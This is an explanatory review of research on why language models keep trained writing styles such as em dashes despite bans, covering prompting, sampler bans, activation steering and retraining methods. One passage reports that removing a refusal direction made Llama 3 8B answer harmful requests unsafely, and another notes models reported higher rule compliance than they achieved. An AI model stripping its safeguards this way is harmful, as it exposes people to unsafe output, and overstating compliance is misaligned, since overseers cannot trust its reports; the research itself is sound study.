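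If the ban on em dashes weakens only in copies trained on em dashes, and the ban on parentheses only in copies trained on parentheses, the cause is specific to the trained style. If both bans weaken in every copy, including the coin-flip copies, training has damaged instruction following in general. Very long training may also damage the writing. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026), repeated rounds of DPO often amplified a trait, but the text could become short and repetitive. The researcher should therefore exclude checkpoints that no longer write normal essays.

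Longer training will usually also raise the default, so the experiment needs copies with the same default. The penalty for drift makes this possible. With a strong penalty, the default should rise and then level off while training continues, and with a weaker one it should pass the same level much earlier. Suppose both copies put em dashes in 20% of suitable places, one after 200 updates and the other after 6,400. If a ban divides the odds of an em dash by 12 in the first copy and by 4 in the second, the extra training has made the style harder to override, and the strength of the default can't be the reason. The second copy is similar to Adams's overtrained rats, which kept earning food for an action they had already learned.

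Differences of this size are easy to measure. Dividing the odds by 12 would leave em dashes in about 2% of suitable places, and dividing them by 4 would leave them in about 6%. If each 1,000-word essay has 50 suitable places, 100 essays would contain about 100 em dashes in the first case and 300 in the second. Even if dashes cluster within essays, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

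The researcher should also give each checkpoint the yes-or-no recognition test. If the model starts to fail it as the ban loses its effect, the researcher could repeat Dierking and colleagues' repair by training the copy only to judge whether passages contain em dashes. The researcher would then check whether the copy has gone back to obeying the ban.

The last comparison is with a told copy, which would read a sample of the winning and losing answers instead of training on them. It should first use more em dashes under the neutral prompt, to show that it can use what it reads. If it then obeys the ban better than the trained copy does, that is only weak evidence of habit, because trained traits tend to be more robust than prompted ones anyway. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports this of personality traits. *Open Character Training* (2025) also found that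 models with an extra stage of character training stayed in character more often after an earlier out-of-character answer. The told copy is therefore most useful when compared with the whole series of checkpoints, since a habit should widen the gap in how well the two copies obey the ban as training continues, even when their default rates match.

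## Suppressing the style without retraining

Someone who wants an essay without em dashes doesn't need to know whether the model's dashes are a habit. The easiest remedy is to change the prompt, and the next easiest is to have a model rewrite the finished text. Anyone who runs an open model can also block phrases as the model writes, or edit the network's internal activity. This last remedy is the most invasive, but it comes closest to the silencing test in Schulz and Scheuber's proposed experiment.

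### Changing the prompt

*Prompts in the Wild* (2026) found that about 31% of the software prompts it examined included an instruction about what not to do. A prompt writer can usually rephrase such an instruction to describe the text they want. For example, "Join clauses with commas or colons, or start a new sentence" means much the same as "do not use em dashes", but it avoids the risk of priming the model by naming the mark. No published study appears to have compared the two wordings for em dashes.

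Shortening or reformatting a rule makes little difference. Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, gave models programming tasks with six rules each, written as full sentences, short phrases or terse tags. In about 250 runs, compliance did not differ detectably between the three formats. It depended much more on whether a rule opposed the model's defaults. Models followed more than 99% of ordinary rules but broke the rules that opposed their defaults between 10% and 100% of the time, depending on the rule. They also reported higher compliance than they achieved, so their output still has to be checked. Tang varied only the format of each rule, so positive wording might still help.

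Another option is to include examples of the desired style in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues' results suggest that the first few would produce most of the effect. The examples have to be free of the unwanted style, or they will encourage it.

Repeating the rule helps in long conversations. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2024 that models drift noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds. *Drift No More?* (2025) found that the drift eventually leveled off and that reminders of the goal reduced it.

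A model can also become less likely to follow a rule as it works through a single task. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* tested this with Claude models, which read a file of standing rules at the start of each session. One rule told them to begin every function they wrote or changed with a particular comment. In the 1,150 main sessions, all with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the odds of compliance fell by an average of 5.6% with each additional function. At that rate, the odds would fall to about 42% of their starting value over 15 functions. The decline was uneven, and one of the three longer tasks showed no steady decline. In half of the sessions with an omission, the first came by the fourth function, so a reminder would have to come early. The study recommends, but did not test, software that reinserts the rule during the work and an automatic check afterwards.

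The study's null results contradict some common advice. Models complied 60% of the time when the file had 25 lines and 64% when it had 500. Compliance was 68% with the rule at the top of the file and 62% with it at the bottom, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a second file that contradicted the rule made no difference (64% with and without it). The evidence for no effect is good for length and contradiction but weaker for position, where the study could have missed an effect of up to about six points. The rule also required something the models never did by default, and adding a behavior may be easier than giving up a usual one.

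Cutting other rules does help when they constrain the same text. In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) attached ten checkable rules to each of 538 questions, then made shorter versions by removing rules at random, so the shorter lists were not made up of easier rules. Llama 3.3 70B followed 66% of the rules when it had ten and 88% when it had two. As in the coding study, a rule's position had no consistent effect.

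Some rules conflict, such as a minimum of 300 words and a ban on repeating any word. Elder and colleagues scored such conflicts by giving the model each pair of rules several times and counting the answers that broke at least one. With ten rules, compliance was lower where the conflict score was higher (a correlation of −0.37). The score also rises when one rule is difficult by itself, so it measures more than conflict, but a developer can still use it to find rules worth dropping.

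### Rewriting the finished text

In a second pass, a model is given a finished answer and the rules, and asked for a corrected version. Elder and colleagues tried several ways of doing this with five open models. In the most effective, the model wrote five corrected versions and a judge model chose the one that seemed to follow the most rules. This raised Llama 3.3 70B's compliance with ten rules from 66% to 70%. With two rules, the largest gain for any model was seven points.

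The judge limited these gains because it was right only 73% of the time about whether an answer followed a rule. Llama's compliance rose to 75% when a program that could check the rules exactly made the choice instead. A program can also count em dashes, so a second pass for punctuation doesn't need a judge. The program could find every sentence with a dash, ask the model to rewrite only those sentences, and repeat until no dashes remain. Replacing every dash with a comma would take less computation but would leave some sentences ungrammatical.

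To the researchers' surprise, telling the model why its answer had broken a rule made rewriting slightly less effective. Writing five new answers and choosing the best took slightly less computation than writing five corrections, but was less effective. All these methods multiply the amount of text a model has to produce. Rewriting also made a few of the 538 answers (at most 7) stray from the question.

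An AI editor can introduce its own tics. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found that "notably" was 27 times as common in AI-edited text as in human writing, and "consequently" 21 times. The editing prompts included broad requests, such as paraphrasing a passage. An editor asked to change only the sentences that break a rule has less room to add anything.

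A human editor won't necessarily remove the style either. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited AI-written drafts and removed only 23% of the 254 em dashes. Their task was to make the text match their personal style, so they may have been happy with many of the dashes they left.

### Blocking a phrase as the model writes

Software that runs a model can also prevent it from completing a phrase. The simplest method is to set a token's probability to zero. This may be enough for an em dash, if the ban covers every token containing one. It works badly for words and phrases because many share their first token. If "catatonic" consists of the tokens "cat" and "atonic", banning "cat" would also block every other word that begins with that token.

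Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, avoid this by waiting until the whole phrase has appeared. Suppose "voice barely above a whisper" is on the list of banned phrases. When the model completes it, the Antislop sampler goes back to "voice", lowers that token's probability and picks again. The reduction depends on a strength s between 0 and 1:

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s).

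At s = 0.4, a probability of 60% falls to 0.006%, so almost any reasonable alternative becomes more likely. At lower strengths, the sampler allows a banned word when nothing else fits. If a user asks for an essay on tapestry, at some point the word "tapestry" might have a probability of 99% and "mural" 0.05%. With s = 0.2, "tapestry" falls to 0.99%, which is still about 20 times as likely as "mural". A filter then discards "mural" as too unlikely and keeps "tapestry".

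Paech and colleagues tested the sampler on Google's Gemma 3 12B with lists of 2,000 to 8,000 overused words and phrases. At full strength, it removed all of them without lowering the quality of the stories, as scored by GPT-5. With the longest list, banning the first token of each entry instead reduced the score from 68 out of 100 to 28. The sampler can also block patterns such as "It's not X, it's Y", which it eliminated from the output of another small model.

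The main drawback is that the sampler slows the model down. Banning 1,000 patterns cut generation speed by 69% and banning 8,000 cut it by 96%, so the same text took about 3 and 25 times as long, respectively. Paech and colleagues call these worst-case figures, since few people need to ban so many phrases. The sampler also needs the model's token probabilities, so people can't use it in an ordinary chat app.

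The model may also replace one tic with another. Antislop's settings file recommends at least two rounds of searching for overused phrases, because new ones emerge after the first round of bans. Paech and colleagues also cite earlier research in which models got around bans through small spelling changes or related word forms. A ban on em dashes should therefore cover en dashes and double hyphens too.

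The sampler does not make the model any more obedient. The model still gives the banned phrase a high probability, and the software intervenes afterwards. A perfect result is therefore no evidence about whether the phrase was a habit. (Paech and colleagues also use the sampler's corrections to train the ban into the model.)

### Editing the network's internal activity

As a model reads and writes, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers for every token. This is the model's internal activity. To find the part associated with a style, researchers compare the activity for texts that have the style with the activity for texts that don't:

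style direction = average activity with the style − average activity without it.

They then scale the direction to a length of 1. Adding a multiple of it to the model's activity as it writes should make the style more likely, and subtracting it should make the style less likely.

Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, computed such directions from 10,000 requests, each given to the model with and without a system prompt asking for the style. They then edited the weights once, so the change adds no cost while the model is running. To remove a style, the edit subtracts the part of each layer's output that lies along the direction:

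new output = old output − α × (amount along the direction) × direction.

For example, if a layer's output were just the two numbers (3, 4) and the style direction were (1, 0), the output's component along that direction would be 3. With α = 1, subtracting this component would give (0, 4), which removes the style and leaves the rest unchanged. Adding the component instead would strengthen the style.

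Xu and Sheng used the method to add eight styles, including concise, poetic and French, to Llama 3 8B. After the edit, 95% of the answers had the requested style, with an average quality score of 7.13 out of 10. An ordinary system prompt did better on both measures (99% and 7.62), although they write that the edit achieved much higher adherence. The edit did better at combining two styles (92% to 95%, against 75% for a system prompt). The edit lowered most benchmark scores by a point or less, but it lowered the score on a truthfulness test by more than three points.

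None of those eight experiments removed a style. But Xu and Sheng removed the direction associated with refusing harmful requests, and the share of such requests that Llama 3 8B answered unsafely rose from 5% to 84%. Removing one direction can evidently suppress a behavior that developers deliberately trained.

Other studies found larger drops in performance. Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, used an automatic steering tool to make two Llama models adopt behaviors such as humor or formality while answering exam questions. The tool changed the behavior somewhat more than a prompt did, but the smaller model's accuracy was 46% with steering and 66% with a prompt, and the larger model's was 73% and 87%. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that steering cut a coherence score from about 88 to 49, and concluded that it was unsuitable for precise formatting.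 Gentler steering may be a reasonable compromise. In *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025), a study of summaries, combining it with a prompt balanced control and quality better than either did alone.

The results also depend on the style. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested directions for 36 styles in two models. Bulleted lists and formal tone were among the easiest to produce in both, while rhyme and conditional expressions were among the hardest. They suggest that styles affecting a whole text are easier to steer than local devices, so em dashes may be hard to remove this way. Many directions also worked less well when the task changed to writing emails or summaries. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that even within a single task, steering can have the opposite of the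 intended effect on some inputs.

To suppress a word, researchers should compute a direction in the model's activations from texts or instructions that call for the word, then subtract it. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) also tested adding directions computed from instructions to avoid a word, but some of them made the word more likely.

### Strengthening the instruction instead

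Another approach leaves the style alone and amplifies the instruction. At each token, the software computes the model's probabilities with and without the instruction, then exaggerates the difference. For any two competing tokens, such as an em dash and a comma, this amounts to

log-odds at level α = log-odds by default + α × effect of the instruction.

Level 1 is the ordinary effect of the instruction, and level 2 applies that effect twice. If a ban on dashes normally divides the odds of a dash rather than a comma by 3, it would divide them by 9 at level 2.

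This method has to run the model twice for every token. *DIAL* (2026) avoids this by training a small add-on to imitate the result in a single run, while the model's own weights stay fixed. On Gemma 2 9B, the add-on kept 96% to 99% of the original speed. Combining it with a prompt also improved compliance with rules that a program can check. However, text becomes less coherent above level 2. Because the method amplifies any instruction that has some effect, its success would not show whether the original problem was a habit or a strong default.

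### What preference tuning changes inside the model

Researchers can also look for the internal features that preference tuning uses. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) did this with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into thousands of features, many with a recognizable meaning such as list formatting or flattery. They kept the weights of two Gemma 2 models fixed and trained a small adapter to turn features up or down so that the models favored preferred answers over rejected ones.

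The adapter relied heavily on style-related features. The share of active features related to style and formatting rose from 19% to about 50% in the smaller model and from 12% to about 42% in the larger one. The share related to matters such as honesty and safety fell by roughly half in both. In the smaller model, a feature for dashes, including em dashes, was among the ten the adapter amplified most.

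To check whether these changes mattered, Ferrao and colleagues canceled the adapter's changes to one group of features at a time. In the smaller model, canceling the style changes raised the error on the preference data from 2.58 to 5.12, while canceling the honesty and safety changes raised it only to 2.63. The pattern was weaker in the larger model, where the error rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style changes and to 2.67 without the honesty and safety changes. These results fit the evidence that preference data reward style. But another language model had sorted the features into groups, and its labels agreed only moderately with human labels. An adapter that acts on one layer may also learn different things from ordinary preference tuning, which changes weights throughout the network.

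Ferrao and colleagues then trained new adapters that could not change the style features. The table compares these adapters with the first adapters and the original models. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

| Model | Version | Truthfulness score | Math score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Original | 55.8 | 53.5 | 8.5% |
| | Adapter | 56.1 | 7.1 | 1.0% |
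| | Adapter without style features | 60.1 | 2.0 | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Original | 61.0 | 75.7 | 34.7% |
| | Adapter | 62.1 | 0.0 | 0.2% |
| | Adapter without style features | 62.8 | 18.6 | 5.6% |

Excluding style improved truthfulness and restored some of the lost answer quality, but both models still wrote far worse answers than before. In math, the larger model recovered slightly and the smaller one got worse. Ferrao and colleagues suggest that in the smaller model, the features labeled as style also serve other functions. If so, switching them off may remove more than the style.

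### Does removing the style restore obedience?

If a style is a habit, suppressing the internal activity that produces it should make the model follow instructions again. No published study appears to have tested this by removing a style direction from a model that was ignoring an instruction not to use that style. Ferrao and colleagues measured preferences and general abilities, and Xu and Sheng measured how well a model adopted a style.

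With an open model, a researcher could compute an em dash direction from pairs of passages that differ only in punctuation, then have the model write essays with and without that direction removed, and with and without an instruction banning em dashes. Removing the direction could reduce em dashes just by weakening a strong default, so the reduction would be evidence of better instruction-following only if the ban also became more effective.

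Suppose the model puts em dashes in 50% of suitable places by default and 25% under the ban, so the ban divides the odds by 3. Suppose also that removing the direction lowers the default to 20%. If the ban still divides the odds by 3, the model will use dashes in about 8% of suitable places under the ban, and the removal has only weakened the default. If the ban now divides the odds by 20, the rate will be only about 1%, which suggests that the removed activity had been interfering with the instruction.

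The edited model should still be able to use em dashes when a user asks for them. If it can't, the edit has removed the ability to produce the mark, not just the habit of using it. The model should also still pass the recognition test and perform normally on unrelated tasks. As a control, the researcher could remove a random direction of the same size, since any damage to the network might change how it responds to a ban.

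Bulleted lists might be a better first test than em dashes. Subbiah and colleagues found lists among the easiest styles to steer in both of their models, so if steering failed to make the model follow the instruction, a wrong steering direction would be a less likely explanation.

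## Retraining the model so that instructions govern style

A developer can retrain a model to make a style rarer everywhere or to make the model follow instructions about it, and can achieve either without the other. Suppose a model puts em dashes in 20% of suitable places by default, in 8% when a user forbids them, and in 75% when a user asks for many, perhaps for a parody of Emily Dickinson. The table shows how two kinds of retraining might change these invented rates.

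| Version | Default | Dashes forbidden | Dashes requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20% | 8% | 75% |
| Retrained to use fewer dashes | 0.5% | 0.2% | 6% |
| Retrained to follow instructions | 20% | 0.2% | 90% |

Retraining the model to use dashes rarely divided the odds of a dash by 50 under every prompt. Telling it not to use dashes still only divided the odds by 3, as it did before, and the model could no longer write the parody, which needs dashes. Retraining the model to follow instructions didn't change how often it used dashes by default, but it strengthened the effect of both the ban and the request for the parody. A user who only ever forbids dashes couldn't tell the two retrained models apart.

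### Making a style rarer

OpenAI removed the reward that had encouraged its models to mention goblins, to make those mentions rarer. A developer who doesn't know which reward to remove can train directly against the unwanted words. Paech and colleagues developed a method for this, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), partly because their Antislop sampler slows a model down so much.

The sampler's corrections supply the training data. Each time the model begins a banned phrase, the software saves an example with three parts:

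1. The unfinished text, including the prompt, up to the point where the phrase began. A story might have reached "Once upon a time, Princess".
2. The rejected token, which starts the banned phrase. Here it is "Elara", a name that Gemma 3 12B used about 85,000 times as often as people do.
3. Several alternatives that the model also found plausible at that point, such as "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde".

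Training then adjusts the scores that the model gives to these tokens. For each alternative, the penalty is

penalty = log(1 + e^(m − gap)), where gap = score of the alternative − score of the rejected token.

The margin m is 2 by default. If "Freya" scores 3 points below "Elara", the gap is −3 and the penalty is about 5. Training reduces the penalty by raising the score of "Freya" and lowering that of "Elara". An alternative counts for less as it nears the margin and stops counting once it leads the rejected token by 2 points, when it is about seven times as likely. Without this cutoff, training would keep pushing the scores apart long after the model had stopped preferring "Elara".

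Two more penalties limit side effects. The first grows with the square of any change in the scores of tokens other than the rejected token and its alternatives. The second does the same for the rejected token and its alternatives, but only after their scores have moved by a set amount, because training has to change them. Both penalties apply to scores rather than probabilities because probabilities must add up to 1. Lowering the probability of "Elara" raises the probability of every other token even if their scores stay the same, so a penalty on changes in probability would disturb the scores of unrelated words.

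Paech and colleagues compared FTPO with direct preference optimization (DPO) on the same examples, although DPO used only one alternative from each example. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B with lists of 2,000 and 8,000 banned phrases. Language models judged the quality of short pieces and of stories of about 30,000 tokens. Vocabulary diversity is shown relative to the original model.

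| Version | Reduction in banned phrases | Short pieces | Long stories | Vocabulary diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO removed more of the phrases in the shorter list than DPO did, and it did much less damage with either list. It did lower the model's accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 59.0% to 55.9% with the shorter list, though not with the longer one. DPO might have looked better with a stronger penalty for drift. When Paech and colleagues raised this penalty, β, from 0.1 to 1 in a test with 1,000 phrases, the DPO-trained model kept almost all of its writing quality, but DPO removed only 75% of the phrases, compared with 94% for FTPO.

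The safeguards account for much of FTPO's advantage. With the cutoff effectively disabled, the model used 98% fewer banned phrases, but its writing score fell to 19.6 as the text degenerated into repetitions of single words. When the researchers made the penalty on the rejected token and its alternatives eight times as strong, quality held up but banned phrases fell by only 56%. Llama 3.3 70B was more fragile, so they had to restrict training to its output layer, and banned phrases fell by only 66%.

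None of the training examples includes an instruction to use or avoid a phrase, so FTPO can't directly teach the model what a ban means. Paech and colleagues tested the opposite request by asking for a 500-word story that used a banned phrase exactly three times. They report that their methods still allow the phrase when a task requires it. But they didn't test whether the model is any better at following a user's instruction to avoid some other phrase after FTPO.

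### Pairs that reverse with the instruction

A developer can teach a model to follow style instructions by using the same two answers twice. For example, given two versions of an essay, one with em dashes and one with commas, the developer marks the version with commas as better when the instruction is "do not use em dashes" and the version with dashes as better when the instruction is "use em dashes freely".

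A model can't do better on both pairs just by changing its default. Suppose training changes the log-odds of the dashed version by x under both instructions. The DPO loss for the two pairs together is

loss = log(1 + e^(βx)) + log(1 + e^(−βx)),

which is smallest when x = 0. The loss falls only if the log-odds go down under the ban and up under the request, so these pairs reward the model for responding more strongly to the instruction. A developer who also wants a lower default can add a neutral prompt under which the version with commas wins.

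*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained models to follow length instructions by adding word limits to the prompts in ordinary preference comparisons. If people preferred a 200-word answer to a 120-word one, the longer answer still wins under a 210-word limit but loses under a 150-word limit. The study compared a version of Llama 2 70B trained this way with versions trained by ordinary DPO and by a form of DPO that penalizes long answers.

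| Training | Word limits broken | Average words when the prompt sets no limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 65.8% | 211 |
| DPO with a penalty on length | 45.0% | 187 |
| DPO with word limits in the prompts | 7.1% | 220 |

The penalty made answers shorter, but the model still broke almost half of the length limits. Training with limits in the prompts nearly eliminated violations without shortening ordinary answers. When the researchers cut the limits to a tenth, the model trained with ordinary DPO broke almost all of them, while the model trained with limits broke fewer than 10%. But they stated the limit with the same sentence in training and testing, so the result doesn't show that the model would obey limits worded differently.

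Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, taught models to avoid a topic named in the prompt. For example, a chatbot that helps students apply to British universities might be instructed not to discuss American ones. The researchers generated 162,000 conversations in which the chatbot mentioned the forbidden topic, then had a model rewrite the chatbot's last reply to leave that topic out. DPO training treated the rewritten reply as preferred and the original as rejected. Because the forbidden topic varied between conversations, a model could not succeed by learning to avoid just one topic.

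Before this training, OpenHermes 13B mentioned the topic in 34% of test conversations, whether or not the prompt forbade it. Afterwards, it still mentioned the topic in 34% of conversations when the prompt did not forbid it, but in only 15% when it did, so the ban now reduced the odds of a mention by a factor of about 3. The test topics did not appear in the training data, so the model had learned something more general than a list of subjects to avoid.

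Later work extended the approach to prompts with many rules, where training on ordinary comparisons can reward an answer for breaking a rule. For example, one answer might keep to a word limit and a friendly tone but use banned em dashes, while another avoids the dashes but breaks the other two rules. If the answer that follows more rules wins, the model learns to prefer an answer with dashes even though the prompt bans them. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, solve this by reversing every rule that the winning answer broke. "Do not use em dashes" would become "use em dashes", so the winner now follows every rule in the prompt. They then do the same for the other answer, which wins under its own edited set of rules.

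With this method, Llama 3.1 8B scored 67.1 on a test of following system prompts over several turns, compared with 62.5 after ordinary DPO and 52.1 before either kind of training. On a second test, the original model scored 66.6. Ordinary DPO hardly improved that score, while reversing the rules raised it to 69.2.

Gallego (2025), in *Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data*, applied reversed pairs to writing style. A stronger model wrote two reviews of a film, one fragmented and absurd and the other conventional. The training data marked each review as preferred under a system prompt that described its style and as rejected under the other prompt. Gallego trained five models on 900 such comparisons, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge whether their answers matched the requested level of each style. Mistral Nemo 12B improved the most in rank correlation, and its accuracy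 rose from 60% to 83%. The other four models' accuracy rose by 9 to 26 percentage points. But the test reused the style prompts from training, so it does not show how the models would handle styles they were not trained on.

Models still have difficulty following length instructions. *LARFT* (2026) attributes these failures to models lacking a clear internal representation of length. It combines reinforcement learning on length instructions with training that teaches the model to identify how long its answers are. The second kind of training resembles the recognition questions that restored obedience in Dierking and colleagues' experiment. An em dash is much easier to recognize than a 300-word answer, so a model that fails to follow a ban on dashes may gain less from such training.

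### Tying the style to a prompt

If good training answers contain an unwanted style, a developer can use inoculation prompting to keep that style out of the model's default output without rewriting the answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model then answered other questions that way. When they added the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model later answered ordinary questions in English, though still often in capitals.

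They suggest that the prompt makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its behavior everywhere. A developer could similarly add "You use many em dashes" to the prompts for training answers that contain them. The style should then become less common by default but remain available on request.

Telling the model not to use the style might trigger it instead. In earlier work on inoculation, even a negated version of the training prompt often brought the behavior back, and "do not use em dashes" looks a lot like a negated version of "use many em dashes".

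*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) addresses this problem by adding the inoculation prompt only to examples with the unwanted trait. Clean examples get a roughly equal mixture of neutral prompts, unrelated statements and two kinds of negation, one of which tells the model to reject the inoculation prompt. For em dashes, this would mean pairing many versions of the ban with answers that contain no dashes.

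### Spectrum Tuning

Other researchers have tried to make models more responsive to the prompt in general. *Spectrum Tuning* began with the finding that instruction tuning often makes models harder to steer. Steering here mostly means learning from examples in the prompt. In one task, a model must predict a person's answer to a World Values Survey question from that person's answers to several others. It can't rely on the most common answer, because answers vary from person to person.

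The loss was specific to this kind of task. On eight datasets with a single correct answer to each question, examples in the prompt worked at least as well after instruction tuning as before in nearly every comparison. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that tuning creates expectations too strong for the examples to override. Those expectations could be either a habit or a strong default, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

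Their remedy, published in October 2025, is a different kind of fine-tuning. They assembled more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, each with many acceptable answers or with answers that vary from person to person. Each training text contains a task description and a series of examples in random order. The model learns to predict the answers but not the description or the questions. To predict the first answer, it has to spread its probability over everything that fits the description. To predict later answers, it has to adjust to the examples it has already seen. The researchers omit the description from a fifth of the texts so the model also learns to work from examples alone.

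They applied the method to the base versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tested the results on tasks from new sources. Compared with the base models, accuracy improved in 3 of 15 cases, fell in 2 and did not change significantly in the other 10. The method therefore mostly preserves a base model's existing steerability. It has a larger effect on variety. Given only a description of a task with many valid answers, Gemma trained this way produced an average of 40.5 different valid answers in 100 attempts, compared with 6.2 for the standard instruction-tuned version.

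Spectrum Tuning may be the wrong tool for enforcing a ban on em dashes, because the tuned models often failed to follow precise requests such as "In five words". The researchers say this still needs improvement. The method looks more promising for a user who supplies samples of their own writing and wants the model to match them.

### Training on conflicting goals

*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for cases where two instructions compete. Developers usually want a model to prioritize the system prompt over a user's request, and a user's request over text that a tool returns. Existing training data covered conflicts in which at least one side was a restriction, such as a length limit. Chen and colleagues added conflicts between two complete tasks.

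In one example, the system prompt tells the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user's message tells it to swap the capital and small letters in the system prompt. The right answer is the user's message, unchanged, inside the tags, and the wrong answer is the system prompt with its letters swapped. A short program can compute both answers, so the training needs no human or AI judge. When the two instructions switch positions, the right answer changes too, so the model cannot just learn to favor one of the tasks.

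Chen and colleagues generated 9,544 such conflicts and trained two models on them with DPO. They then used four existing benchmarks to compare performance when instructions conflicted with performance when they did not:

conflict resistance = score with a conflict / score without one.

Scores on tests with conflicting instructions rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5 9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B, with improvements in all ten categories. Adding the new examples to 6,306 conflicts of the older kinds raised scores by 18.0 points for Qwen and 10.5 for Gemma, compared with training on the older kinds alone. The average score on eight tests without conflicts rose by 1.7 points for Qwen and fell by 1.1 for Gemma. Although the training exercises were artificial, they helped with realistic tasks, including requests in six languages and instructions hidden in web pages or files.

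But the study did not test whether this training helps a model override a trained style, which is not an instruction. The training could even hurt some users. If a company's system prompt asks for dramatic prose full of dashes and a user forbids them, a model trained this way should be more likely to follow the company's prompt. Training only on conflicts can also make a model overcorrect. In a few cases, conflict resistance exceeded 100%, meaning that the model did its task better with a conflict than without one. Chen and colleagues recommend adding examples without conflicts. Training on style bans would also need examples without bans, or the model might avoid dashes that nobody has forbidden.

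### Replacing a habit or suppressing it

Psychologists also distinguish between replacing a habitual response and stopping it. A person who reaches for a biscuit on entering the kitchen could drink a glass of water instead, resist the urge, or keep no biscuits at home. In theory, only drinking the water changes what the kitchen prompts the person to do. Clinicians treat medical tics in a similar way. According to *Pro-environmental habits*, habit reversal training teaches patients to notice the cue and respond with a competing action.

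The evidence that replacement works better is weak. *Habit degradation strategies promote faster early reductions in unhealthy snacking habit strength* (Edgren, Baretta and Inauen, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 313 people to one of these three strategies or a control group and followed them for 13 weeks. Snacking habits weakened in every group, including the control group. The people with a strategy improved faster in the first week, but the researchers found no difference between the strategies. Participants rated their own habits and did not always follow their assigned strategy, so the trial could have missed a real difference.

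FTPO resembles replacement because it trains the model to prefer specific alternatives. DPO also trained the model to prefer an alternative, so the reason to choose FTPO is not this resemblance but that it outperformed DPO.

Research on how old responses return is more useful because it suggests what to test. When an action stops earning a reward, an animal gradually stops performing it. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes this process, called extinction, as learning to inhibit the action in a particular place without erasing the original learning. If the experimenter then moves the animal to a different box, the action can return. A developer who retrains a model on short stories should therefore also test it on emails, code comments and other languages. Paech and colleagues tested FTPO on a second set of prompts, but those also asked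 for creative writing.

An old response can also return when its replacement is no longer rewarded. Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik studied this effect, called resurgence, in people in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery* (2026). A language model would show a mild version simply because its probabilities must add up to 100%. Suppose a retrained model joins clauses with semicolons 60% of the time, commas 39% and em dashes 1%. If the developer later trains the semicolons down to 10% and the model's scores for the other marks stay the same, the share of em dashes rises to about 2.3%. A larger increase would suggest that the old preference had survived.

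Bernal-Gamboa and colleagues also studied spontaneous recovery, in which a response returns after time has passed. Models have no counterpart to this, because their weights do not change between conversations.

### Checks before accepting a retrained model

A developer should run the same checks on the original and retrained models, using prompts that did not appear in training. For em dashes, the main measurement is still the rate per 1,000 words, both with a neutral prompt and with a prompt that forbids them.

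If the retrained model rarely uses dashes by default, banning them will make little difference. The developer can make dashes more likely by giving the model a passage full of them to continue, then add the ban. A model that has learned to follow the ban should still avoid dashes, while one that has only learned to use fewer may go back to them.

Next, the developer should check that the model can still produce the style on request, for example by asking for an essay with exactly three em dashes or a copy of a quotation that contains one. If the original model succeeded in 95 of 100 attempts and the retrained one succeeds in 60, the retraining has removed some of the ability along with the tendency. That loss might be acceptable if the developer only wanted the style to appear less often, but not if the goal was for the model to follow instructions about it.

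Tests of whether retraining harms other abilities should include long texts and other instructions. In Paech and colleagues' experiment with 2,000 phrases, DPO lowered the quality score by 7% for short pieces but by 29% for long stories, so a test of only short pieces would have missed most of the damage. A model might also obey a ban on dashes but become worse at keeping to a word limit.

To find substitute tics, the developer can compare how often the two models use every punctuation mark and common phrase, and look for any that have become much more frequent. The developer should also count close variants separately. In the Taboo experiment in *Don't Say It!*, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b never used a forbidden word in its exact form when it could reason first, but it still used related forms.

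The last check is whether the style comes back, since developers often continue to train a model or use its answers to train the next one. The developer can fine-tune one copy of the retrained model on ordinary answers without em dashes and repeat the measurements. The developer can also fine-tune a second copy on answers that contain em dashes, and give the same training to a comparison model that has the same low default rate but never favored them. If the retrained model returns to its old rate after 50 updates and the comparison model needs 500 to reach that rate, the retraining had suppressed the preference without erasing it. After each round of further training, the developer should also retest whether the model obeys a ban on em dashes, because obedience could weaken even if the default rate stays low.
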